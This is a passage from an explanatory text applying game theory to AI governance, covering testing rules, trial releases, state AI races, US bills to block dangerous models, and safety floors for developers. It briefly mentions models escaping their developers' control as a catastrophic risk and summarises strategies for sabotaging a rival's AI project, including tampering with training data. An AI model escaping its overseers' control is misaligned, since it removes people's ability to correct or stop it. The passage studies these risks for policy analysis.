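In a tree with chance nodes, the gaps between a player's payoffs determine which risks that player would accept. The developer gets 7 from releasing a tested model that causes no accident. Releasing an untested model gives it 10 without an accident and −10 with one. If *p* is the chance of an accident, the expected payoff from untested release is 10 − 20*p*, which equals 7 when *p* is 0.15. If testing removed all risk, this developer would therefore accept up to a 15 per cent chance of an accident to avoid testing.

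The same calculation for the regulator gives 6 − 50*p* = 5, so *p* is 0.02. The regulator would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in exchange for earlier access. A modeller can ask officials in plain language whether they accept that trade-off. If they would accept only a 1 per cent chance, an accident should lower their payoff by 100 instead of 50.

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between a player's payoffs affect that player's choices. Doubling all of the developer's payoffs, or adding 100 to each, would change none of its choices. Because each player's scale and zero point are arbitrary, one player's numbers can't be compared with another's. The developer's 8 and the regulator's 1 don't show that the developer benefits more from untested release, and their sum has no meaning. A modeller who wants to say which outcome is best for society needs to measure the payoffs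 in a common unit, such as money.

### Catastrophes and harm to others

If a catastrophe has a payoff of minus infinity, every option with any chance of catastrophe has an expected payoff of minus infinity too, so a 10 per cent risk counts as no worse than a 2 per cent one. In practice, safety regulators accept finite trade-offs. Murray and colleagues point out that the American aviation regulator requires catastrophic aircraft failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, rather than impossible.

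A company's loss from a catastrophe has a limit that society's doesn't. Once damages have bankrupted a developer, a disaster ten times as large costs it nothing more. In a tree with several sizes of accident, the regulator's losses should therefore keep growing after the developer's have levelled off.

Smaller harms to other people also affect a developer only if they lead to fines, lawsuits, lost customers or a bad conscience. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) studied how often such harms affect the developer in ways that matter to investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so the study checked whether companies' filings before and after each of 1,901 AI incidents mentioned that type of risk.

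The filings disclosed the type of risk behind 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but 2 per cent of harms to social systems, such as damage to news media or democracy. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the first type of risk but not the second.

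Filings are indirect evidence about decisions, since managers may care about harms they have no duty to report to investors. Still, the pattern supports leaving most harm to others out of a developer's payoff unless some specific mechanism would make the developer bear it. In the testing-rule game, the developer loses twice as much from an accident as it gains from immediate release, while the regulator loses more than eight times as much as it gains from untested use.

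### A trial release as a chance event

Chance nodes can represent learning as well as accidents. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that can release an AI system to a limited number of users, see what happens, and then decide whether to release it to everyone. Their revised version of May 2026 gives the probability that a trial with *μ* users produces useful information as

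π(*μ*) = (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*

where *κ* is the number of users at which a trial is certain to be informative, and *α* is between 0 and 1. If *κ* is a million and *α* is ½, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of revealing something, and one with 250,000 users has a 50 per cent chance. Each extra user adds less than the one before.

```
Developer ── trial with μ users ── Chance
├─ information (π) → Developer
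│  ├─ releases to all
│  └─ withdraws
└─ no information (1 − π) → Developer
   ├─ releases to all
   └─ withdraws
```

The developer sells the system for the highest price *p* that users will pay. Each additional user does an expected harm *h* to each of the *N* households in the country. The developer suffers only *χh*, where *χ* is 1 if the harm affects the developer as much as it affects a household and 0 if the harm doesn't affect the developer. The developer therefore wants a full release whenever *p* is at least *χh*, while society gains only if *p* is at least (*N* + *χ*)*h*. The developer is also at least as optimistic as society about *h*, which widens the gap.

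When a full release looks too risky, a trial can still be worth its cost because of what it may reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best number of users is

*μ* = *κ*(*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

up to a maximum of *κ*. Λ is the expected future benefit of the information divided by the immediate net cost of each trial user. It is higher for the developer than for society, because the developer ignores most of the harm. With *α* at ½, a developer whose Λ is twice society's wants a trial four times as large. In this model, then, developers are willing to run trials but expose too many people to them.

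Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the regulator taxes harm after it happens, and the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs, the developer makes the choices that are best for society. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, and one that believes its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, whatever the tax rate.

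The regulator could instead tax expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. It would still need to correct for the developer's beliefs about its exposure to the harm and about the value of a trial. A pessimistic developer would pay less, because it already runs smaller trials. Every developer would therefore claim to be pessimistic, and the regulator couldn't tell which ones were sincere. If it charged everyone the same rate per user, developers with different beliefs would run trials of different sizes, and the rate couldn't be right for all of them.

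Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage policy solves this problem. The regulator first either approves a full release or limits the developer to a trial of the size that is best for society. After the trial, it either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer would prefer a larger trial than the limit allows, so they all run the largest trial permitted, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

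The conclusion depends on developers being at least as optimistic as the regulator. A limit can shrink a trial that is too large, but it can't make a very worried developer run a larger one. "Best for society" means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right about the risks, the policy needlessly delays a useful product.

Withdrawal must also be possible. If a release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a trial serves no purpose, and the regulator can only approve or forbid the release at the start. Finally, the comparison assumes a tax at a constant rate per user. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the best trial size would work as well as a limit, but it would effectively be one.

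Guerreiro and colleagues expect taxes or liability to work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. But if a developer never has to pay more than its revenue, taxes on actual harm fail even when everyone agrees about the risks, while the two-stage policy still works.

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example, though that project also gave defenders a head start.

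### Two models of rival states

The choice of payoffs can determine whether rivals in a model cooperate. *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers an agreement between two states to follow common rules on AI. The guarantees are devices attached to AI chips that let each state verify how the other uses its chips. A state can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other state discovers a breach, both race.

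Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning a race is worth *U*(*W*). Losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. *P*(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the chance that the state that broke the agreement first would win. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if

*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1

In their example, Aarne and Petrie set *U*(*W*) at 1.5 and *P*(doom) at 0.1. The agreement then holds if *P*(*W*|*D*) is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. If the devices revealed breaches so quickly that breaking the agreement gave no head start, *P*(*W*|*D*) would be about 0.5, and the agreement would hold easily.

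A high enough risk of catastrophe makes the agreement stable even if the first state to break it is sure to win any race that doesn't end in catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie say the risk must exceed 1/*U*(*W*), but their inequality implies a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). If *U*(*W*) is 1.5, that threshold is one third, not two thirds.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that was almost indifferent to gaining more power would put the value near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put it between 2 and 10. At 2, the agreement fails once the first state to break it has a 56 per cent chance of winning. At 10, an 11 per cent chance is enough. The low score for losing also makes the agreement more likely to hold. If losing were worth 0.5, because a state would rather be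 dominated by a rival than destroyed, the threshold in the original example would fall from 74 to 61 per cent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives catastrophe a separate score. Each state either pauses, which makes its own AI completely safe, or races, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. When both make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*))

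where Δ is its lead and *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology. This is a logistic curve: the chance is one half when the states are level and approaches 1 as the lead grows. A smaller *σ* makes a given lead more decisive. Racing against a state that pauses raises a player's chance to *P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*B*)), where *B* = 0.15/*σ*.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, and at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. If *s* is the chance that a state's AI is safe (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races), its expected payoff is

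*P*(win) × [*s*(own) − (1 − *s*(own))*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*s*(rival)(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*(rival))*C*]

If two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 0.82, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when *C* is 1.59 or more. If the rival races, pausing makes sense only at a much higher *C*, because the state that pauses will probably lose and still faces the rival's unsafe AI.

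| Winner's advantage | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | *C* ≥ 1.59 | *C* ≥ 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7 | *C* ≥ 0.81 | *C* ≥ 5.91 |

In the winner-takes-all case, both states race if *C* is below 1.59 and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values there are two equilibria, so each state should do whatever it expects its rival to do.

This result depends on the cost of catastrophe, *C*. Unlike an earlier model of AI races, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets *C* exceed 1, so a catastrophe can do more harm than a safe win does good. If *C* were limited to 1, racing would be the only equilibrium when *W* = 1 and the states are level.

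The two models also differ in their assumptions about peace. Aarne and Petrie treat an agreement as a lasting balance of power worth 1 to each side. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one of the states still wins after both pause. With *W* = 1, a pause is therefore worth 0.5 to each of two evenly matched states, and winning is worth twice as much as pausing. If catastrophe is no worse than losing, Aarne and Petrie's formula gives 2 × 0.85 × 0.82 = 1.39 for this case, which is above 1, so the agreement would collapse.

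*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that a pause is becoming more realistic, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These signs suggest that *C* is rising, but they can't show whether governments put it above 1.59, let alone 8.86. To estimate *C*, a modeller could ask officials what risk of catastrophe they would accept for a safe win, as with the regulator's trade-off between accidents and earlier access.

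## Solving the tree by backward induction

Once a tree has its probabilities and payoffs, backward induction finds what each player would do at each of their nodes. It starts with the last choices, which are the easiest to solve because only chance can follow them, and works back to the first.

### The procedure

1. Find a chance node whose branches all lead to known payoffs. Average each player's payoffs, weighted by the probabilities, and write the averages in place of the node.
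2. Find a decision node whose branches all lead to known payoffs. Mark the branch that is best for the player who moves there, and write that branch's payoffs, for all players, in place of the node.
3. Repeat until the first node has been replaced.

The marked branches give each player a complete strategy. In step 2, the mover chooses a branch by looking only at its own payoff, and the other players receive their payoffs from that branch.

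The work of backward induction grows with the number of nodes, not the number of strategies. The developer dealing with two countries' rules has 81 strategies, but backward induction needs only four choices, each among three options.

Backward induction works on any finite tree in which every player sees all earlier moves (perfect information). If two regulators choose their rules simultaneously, the modeller cannot solve either choice alone, because the value of each option depends on what the other regulator does. The modeller can still solve the moves that follow, put the results in a payoff table and look for its Nash equilibria. Backward induction starts from the last move, so it does not work on a game that has none.

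The players must also expect each other to reason in this way. A developer that thinks the regulator might act against its own interest has no reason to trust the marked branches. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people reason like this.

### The testing-rule game solved

Averaging at the four chance nodes leaves a smaller tree, with the developer's payoff first in each pair:

```
Regulator
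├─ rule → Developer
│  ├─ tests first             (6.6, 4)
│  └─ releases untested → Regulator
│     ├─ withdraws            (−2, −1)
│     └─ tolerates            (8, 1)
└─ no rule → Developer
   ├─ tests first             (6.6, 4)
   └─ releases untested       (8, 1)
```

The last choice is the regulator's response to a breach. Withdrawing the model gives the regulator −1 and tolerating the breach gives it 1, so it tolerates the breach. The developer foresees this and, under a rule, gets 6.6 from testing and 8 from releasing untested, so it ignores the rule. Without a rule, the developer's payoffs are the same, so it also releases untested.

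The regulator therefore gets 1 whether or not it announces a rule, so factors outside the tree will decide its first move. An agency that dislikes writing rules will announce nothing, and one that wants to appear active will announce a rule that the developer then breaks. In both cases the developer releases the model untested, with a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident.

This tie is harmless because both options lead to the same result, but a tie later in the tree can affect earlier choices. If withdrawing the model were also worth 1 to the regulator, the procedure would give one solution in which the regulator withdraws and the developer tests, and another in which the regulator tolerates and the developer doesn't test. The modeller has to follow each tied option separately and report every solution.

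### Which equilibria survive

A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision node and contains everything that can follow it. With perfect information, every decision node starts one. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. On a finite tree with perfect information, backward induction always finds at least one, and exactly one if no player ever faces a tie between best moves.

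The full payoff table for the testing-rule game shows what this requirement removes. Bold type marks the Nash equilibria.

| Regulator's plan | Developer always tests | Tests only under a rule | Tests only without a rule | Never tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, withdraw after a breach | **6.6, 4** | **6.6, 4** | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |
| Rule, tolerate a breach | 6.6, 4 | 6.6, 4 | 8, 1 | **8, 1** |
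| No rule, but would withdraw | 6.6, 4 | 8, 1 | 6.6, 4 | **8, 1** |
| No rule, and would tolerate | 6.6, 4 | 8, 1 | 6.6, 4 | **8, 1** |

In the two equilibria in the top row, the developer tests because the regulator plans to withdraw an untested model. This is an empty threat, like the plan to refuse every application in the licence game. After a breach, the regulator would do better to tolerate it, so these strategies are not an equilibrium in the subgame that follows. The equilibrium in the third row fails for the same reason, although the faulty plan affects nobody because there is no rule to break.

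In both remaining equilibria, the regulator would tolerate a breach and the developer never tests. A modeller who relied on Nash equilibrium alone could have reported that the rule works.

### Credible threats and commitment

A threat is credible if the player making it would want to carry it out when the time came. The regulator can withdraw the model, and the developer would hate to lose it, but the threat to withdraw it isn't credible because the regulator would suffer too.

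A commitment solves this by binding the regulator in advance. Suppose a law makes withdrawal automatic after a breach, which removes the "tolerates" branch. The developer's payoff is now 6.6 if it tests and −2 if it doesn't, so it tests. The regulator's payoff is 4 with the rule and 1 without it, so it announces the rule. The result is (6.6, 4), and no model is withdrawn.

The regulator gains 3 by giving up an option. In a decision tree, giving up an option can't help because nobody else responds to the loss.

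The commitment works only if the developer knows about it before choosing and the regulator cannot escape it. If a minister with the same payoffs as the regulator can waive the withdrawal, the tree has a new last node where the minister chooses between payoffs of −1 and 1. The minister would grant the waiver, so the developer goes back to skipping the test. If a developer breaks the rule by mistake, a binding commitment also deprives the public of a product that the regulator would rather have left alone.

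Legislators can also change the payoffs at the last node. They might give enforcement to a separate body whose budget or reputation suffers when it ignores breaches. A smaller penalty can also work, because skipping the test gains the developer only 1.4 and a fine that costs it 2 would be enough to deter it. A fine leaves the model in use, and if the regulator gains even slightly from collecting the fine, the threat is credible without any commitment.

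Promises, like threats, have to be credible. A developer will test to avoid withdrawal only if it expects the regulator to leave tested models alone. If the regulator withdrew those too, the developer would get −2 whether or not it tested.

### Powers to block a model in the United States

Several proposals in the US Congress would let the government stop a dangerous AI model, but they differ in who has to act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act also includes a blocking power, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

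Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The developer could then demand a quick hearing and go to court. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, reverses that order. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could block anything. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

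The proposals therefore differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, the model stays off the market. Under the July version of FRONTIER, it stays in use except while an order from Commerce is in force. Under Anthropic's draft, it stays in use until Commerce has won its case.

None of these powers would help the regulator in the testing-rule game, because it prefers an untested model to no model. The procedure matters when a regulator wants to act. Suppose a more cautious regulator loses 100 from an accident instead of 50, so that tolerating an untested release is worth 6 − 0.10 × 100 = −4. If it can withdraw the model by its own order, it will, because withdrawal is worth −1. The developer tests the model because it foresees that the regulator would withdraw an untested one.

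Now suppose the regulator has to convince a court, which costs it 1 in effort whether it wins or loses. The court is a chance node that grants the order with probability *g*:

```
Developer releases untested → Regulator
├─ tolerates                      (8, −4)
└─ petitions → Court
   ├─ grants the order (g)        (−2, −2)
   └─ refuses (1 − g)             (8, −5)
```

If *g* is 0.5, petitioning is worth −3.5 to the regulator, so it petitions. The developer can then expect only 3 from an untested release, so it tests. If *g* is 0.25, petitioning is worth −4.25, so the regulator doesn't petition. A one-in-four chance of losing its model would have been enough to make the developer test, since it could then expect only 5.5 from an untested release. But the developer knows that the regulator won't petition, so it releases the model untested. This example favours the court procedure, because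 it assumes that the court rules before any accident happens.

The details of Anthropic's draft would tend to lower *g* and raise the cost of a petition. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make a detailed case of its own, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

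Going to court first would protect developers from an agency that blocks models for bad reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. The fear of arbitrary orders matters for safety as well as profits, because a developer that expects them has less reason to spend money on tests. The July version of FRONTIER deals with the same problem by setting expiry dates and making the Secretary justify each order at the hearing. This seems the better compromise when the danger is imminent, because losing some weeks of sales to a wrong order is less serious than the deaths a wrong delay could cause.

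Anthropic has promised to rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as Anthropic's published ideas translated into legislative language. Cimino said it left out some of what the company would ultimately like to see in law.

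Both Anthropic's draft and the July version of FRONTIER make Commerce the only federal body that can start the process of blocking a model on these grounds. Whether the threat is credible then depends on what Commerce and its Secretary stand to lose. An official who expects to be blamed for halting a product, but not for a disaster that might have happened anyway, has payoffs much like the regulator's in the testing-rule game.

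Emergency powers are more credible than withdrawal in that game because they apply when inaction looks worst. For the same reason, they do little to make developers run routine tests. A developer that skips a test on a model with no obvious dangers is not at risk of an emergency order, so ordinary fines have to deter it. The July version of FRONTIER sets these fines at up to $1 million per violation per day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), a statement on the outline of the SAFE AI Act, likewise describes civil penalties for violations alongside an emergency power for serious and immediate danger.

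An order to stop creates another decision node, where the developer obeys or defies it. The July version of FRONTIER allows fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defiance. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in almost $14 million a day, so a single fine of that size might not deter it. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations may matter more. A separate bill, which the Office of Rep. Lieu announced in July, would raise the daily maximum for ignoring an emergency shutdown order to $20 million.

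Deadlines can weaken a rule too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that requires an evaluation by CAISI, a federal AI testing body, before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. A developer with something to hide would then do best to submit a complicated model when CAISI is busiest. The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem, because the Secretary's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures, including most of its new safety requirements, would take effect only after 18 months.

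### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

States have no common court or legislature to enforce their threats, so the threats need to be credible without binding law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one such threat already exists. If a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

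They give no payoffs, but a short tree with invented ones captures the argument. State A's payoff comes first:

```
State A
├─ holds back                          (0, 0)
└─ bids for dominance → State B
   ├─ sabotages the project            (−3, −2)
   └─ does nothing → Chance
      ├─ A keeps control (0.8)         (10, −8)
      └─ A loses control (0.2)         (−10, −10)
```

If A bids and B does nothing, B's expected payoff is −8.4, so B prefers sabotage, which gives it −2. A foresees this and holds back, because a sabotaged bid would give it −3 and holding back gives it 0. If A expected B to do nothing, it would bid, since the bid would be worth 6 despite the 20 per cent chance of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk to avoid falling behind a rival.

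The regulator in the testing-rule game would rather tolerate a breach than punish it. B, by contrast, would rather act against A's project than tolerate it, because the project threatens B's survival whether or not A controls the AI. B therefore doesn't need to commit in advance, and uncertainty about A's control hardly affects its decision.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that sabotage is cheap and hard to prevent. A rival could bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data, or hackers could quietly spoil a training run, whose results are unpredictable even without interference. If that failed, the rival could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still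 sabotage the training.

But the threat of sabotage deters A only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose it lowers B's payoff by 2 in any case and stops the project only half the time. A's bid is then worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, so A goes ahead. B still prefers sabotage, at −6.2, to doing nothing. B's threat is therefore credible but doesn't deter A, and the two states end up in the conflict that it was supposed to prevent. More rivals would strengthen deterrence. With two saboteurs who each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the project fails three times in four and A's bid is worth −0.75, so A holds back.

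That is why defences are a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty. Each state would stay vulnerable on purpose so that the others could rely on their threats against it.

B also has to believe that the project is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch several outcomes for an American superintelligence project, including one where the United States gets ahead and keeps control of its AI but doesn't reach superintelligence, and global power shifts little. If B thinks this harmless outcome is 80 per cent likely, doing nothing is worth 0.2 × (−8.4) = −1.68, and B no longer prefers sabotage, which lowers its payoff by 2. It would rather wait for clearer evidence. A can exploit this by advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke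 an attack, until it is too late for sabotage. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument, since there is no agreed way to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development.

The tree also stops too early, because A might retaliate. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of starting a war that is worth −10 to B. B's expected payoff from sabotage then falls to −6, which is still better than the −8.4 from doing nothing. But if B also thinks the project has an even chance of failing, doing nothing is worth −4.2, and B leaves the project alone. A's threat to retaliate only deters B if it is credible, and a war would probably hurt A more than losing a data centre.

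Secrecy causes trouble for both states, because B can't respond to a project it doesn't know about and A won't be deterred by sabotage it doesn't expect. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, with a clear escalation ladder from spying to bombing, and they want inspections so that states needn't depend on spies. Yet the covert attacks they favour would be easy to mistake for ordinary bugs, and a state that blamed a failed training run on its own software would fix the software and try again.

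## Solving a game in which safety is a matter of degree

In the testing-rule game, the developer either tests its model or doesn't, but real developers decide how much to spend on safety. The modeller can use backward induction for such a choice by using calculus to find a formula for each player's best reply.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) solves such a game to find when a weak safety floor does more harm than no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026.

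### Two firms and a safety floor

The two firms are the general-purpose developer and the specialist that adapts the developer's model and sells the product. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer trains the model and runs general evaluations. The medical software company then checks that the model works in a clinic and monitors its errors.

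The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue. In the simplest version, the split is fixed in advance.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level *s*₀, or abstains.
4. The specialist sees *s*₀ and brings the product to a final safety level *s*₁, or abstains.

If either firm abstains, both get nothing. In the full game the firms also invest in performance, but the method is easier to follow with safety alone. The payoffs are then

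developer: *δrs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

where *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, *δ* is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two firms' costs. The specialist pays only for the safety it adds. Costs rise with the square of the work, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

### The best replies

The specialist moves last, so its choice comes first in the solution. One more unit of safety brings it (1 − *δ*)*r* in revenue and costs it 2*c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀), which grows as it does more. Its payoff peaks where the two are equal:

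*s*₁ = *s*₀ + (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁)

Without a rule, then, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done. If the regulator sets a floor *F*₁ above the level the product would otherwise reach, the specialist raises the product to exactly *F*₁, unless it would make a loss by doing so, in which case it abstains.

The developer knows this. Without a rule, each unit of safety the developer supplies raises final safety by one unit, so its payoff is highest at *s*₀ = *δr*/(2*c*₀).

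A floor on the specialist gives the developer a second option. As long as the specialist is only just complying, final safety stays at *F*₁ whatever the developer does, so any safety work by the developer is a cost with no return. The developer's best choice within this range is the least that keeps the specialist in business, which is

*s*₀ = *F*₁ − √((1 − *δ*)*rF*₁/*c*₁)

or zero if that is negative. If the developer has a floor of its own, it can't go below that. To finish the solution, the modeller works out the developer's payoff from each option and picks the higher.

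To solve a continuous game, the modeller therefore has to check both the peak and the points where the other player's behaviour changes, because one of those points may give a higher payoff.

### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, the developer invests 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25, which is half of the 0.50 in revenue, and bears a cost of 0.25², leaving it with 0.1875.

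Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The product already exceeds this floor, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 by itself. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so its payoff rises to 0.245. The specialist's payoff falls to 0.245 − 0.49² = 0.0049, but it stays in the market because leaving would earn it nothing.

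In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by withdrawing its effort, so it carries on as before. A floor above 0.50 can't backfire, because the product has to meet it. A developer with a smaller share of the revenue saves less by withdrawing, so if its share were 20 per cent, safety could fall only from 0.50 to 0.45.

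A very low floor for the developer doesn't solve the problem. With the specialist's floor at 0.49, the developer's floor would have to be about 0.24, which is almost what the developer would invest without any rule.

Other floors have quite different effects:

| Floors | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
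| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 1.0 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor for the developer alone never backfires, because no floor requires the specialist to do the developer's share. But the specialist gets most of the benefit, and the developer ends up worse off than it would be without a rule.

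A strict floor for the specialist alone makes the product just as safe as floors for both firms. The developer then does barely enough to stop the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit. This arrangement is fragile, since a specialist with slightly higher costs than the developer expected would abstain and there would be no product. It is also wasteful, because costs rise with the square of the work, so two firms that each contribute 0.5 spend less in total than two that contribute 0.29 and 0.71.

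### Floors as a commitment

With floors of 0.5 and 1.0, both firms earn more than they do without a rule, although the rule only takes options away from them. They couldn't get the same result by agreement alone. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by going on to 1.0. Stopping would leave the developer with 0.125, so the developer, foreseeing this, invests only 0.25. The floor on the specialist makes its promise to go on to 1.0 credible, as automatic withdrawal did for the regulator's threat in the testing-rule game.

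Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither side knows what the other will choose. The comparison is right about the outcome, but the two sides fail to cooperate in this game because the specialist can't commit to its reply in advance. The specialist sees the developer's investment before choosing, and the developer can predict the specialist's reply exactly, so neither is uncertain about the other's choice.

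Floors of 0.5 and 1.0 are the best pair for the firms in this example. Stricter floors make the product safer but lower each firm's payoff, which falls back to 0.1875 at floors of 0.75 and 1.5. Above a final safety level of 2.0, no division of the work lets both firms break even at an equal split, so they don't make the product.

### The two theorems

Laufer and colleagues prove that neither effect depends on these particular numbers. Their theorems cover the full game, in which each firm also invests in performance, *q*. The cost of an investment is

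*aq*² + 2*kqs* + *bs*²

where *k* measures how the two kinds of work interact. If *k* is positive, safety work makes performance more expensive. If it is negative, each makes the other cheaper. Revenue is *v* for each unit of performance and *w* for each unit of safety.

The backfiring theorem requires *k* to be less than √(*ab*), *aw*/*v* and *bv*/*w* for both firms, which ensures that both would invest in safety as well as performance without a rule. Each firm must also get some share of the revenue. Under these conditions, there is always a safety floor slightly below the unregulated level of final safety that makes the product less safe if it applies only to the specialist. As in the example, because the floor is so close to the unregulated level, the developer loses only a tiny amount of revenue by letting safety fall to it, but saves a substantial part of its costs.

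The printed theorem puts this floor just below the developer's unregulated investment, but the proof uses a floor near final safety. The proof is more reliable here, because in the example a floor just below 0.25 would change nothing.

The second theorem is that floors can also help everyone. It holds under the same limits on the size of *k*, whether *k* is positive or negative. If the developer's floor is a small amount *ε* above its unregulated investment, and the specialist's floor is 2*ε* above unregulated final safety, both firms earn more and the product is safer.

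With safety alone, each firm does *ε* more work than it would have chosen. When *ε* is small, this hardly changes the firm's own payoff, because at its unregulated choice a little more work costs almost exactly what it brings in. The other firm's extra work also brings it revenue at no cost, so both firms gain. In the example, each firm's gain is *ε*/2 − *ε*², which is positive for any *ε* below 0.5 and largest at 0.25.

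The negative limit on *k* matters when safety and performance strongly support each other. The market may then already reward enough joint investment that extra floors make the product safer without making the firms richer.

### Performance as a second attribute

Laufer and colleagues also solved the full game by computer for 105,651 pairs of floors and found both effects. They assumed an even split, set all costs and revenues to 1, and left out any interaction between safety and performance. Without a rule, each firm gets 0.375. A floor of 0.49 for the specialist still leads the developer to stop all safety work, but the specialist now keeps 0.19 because it also earns money from performance.

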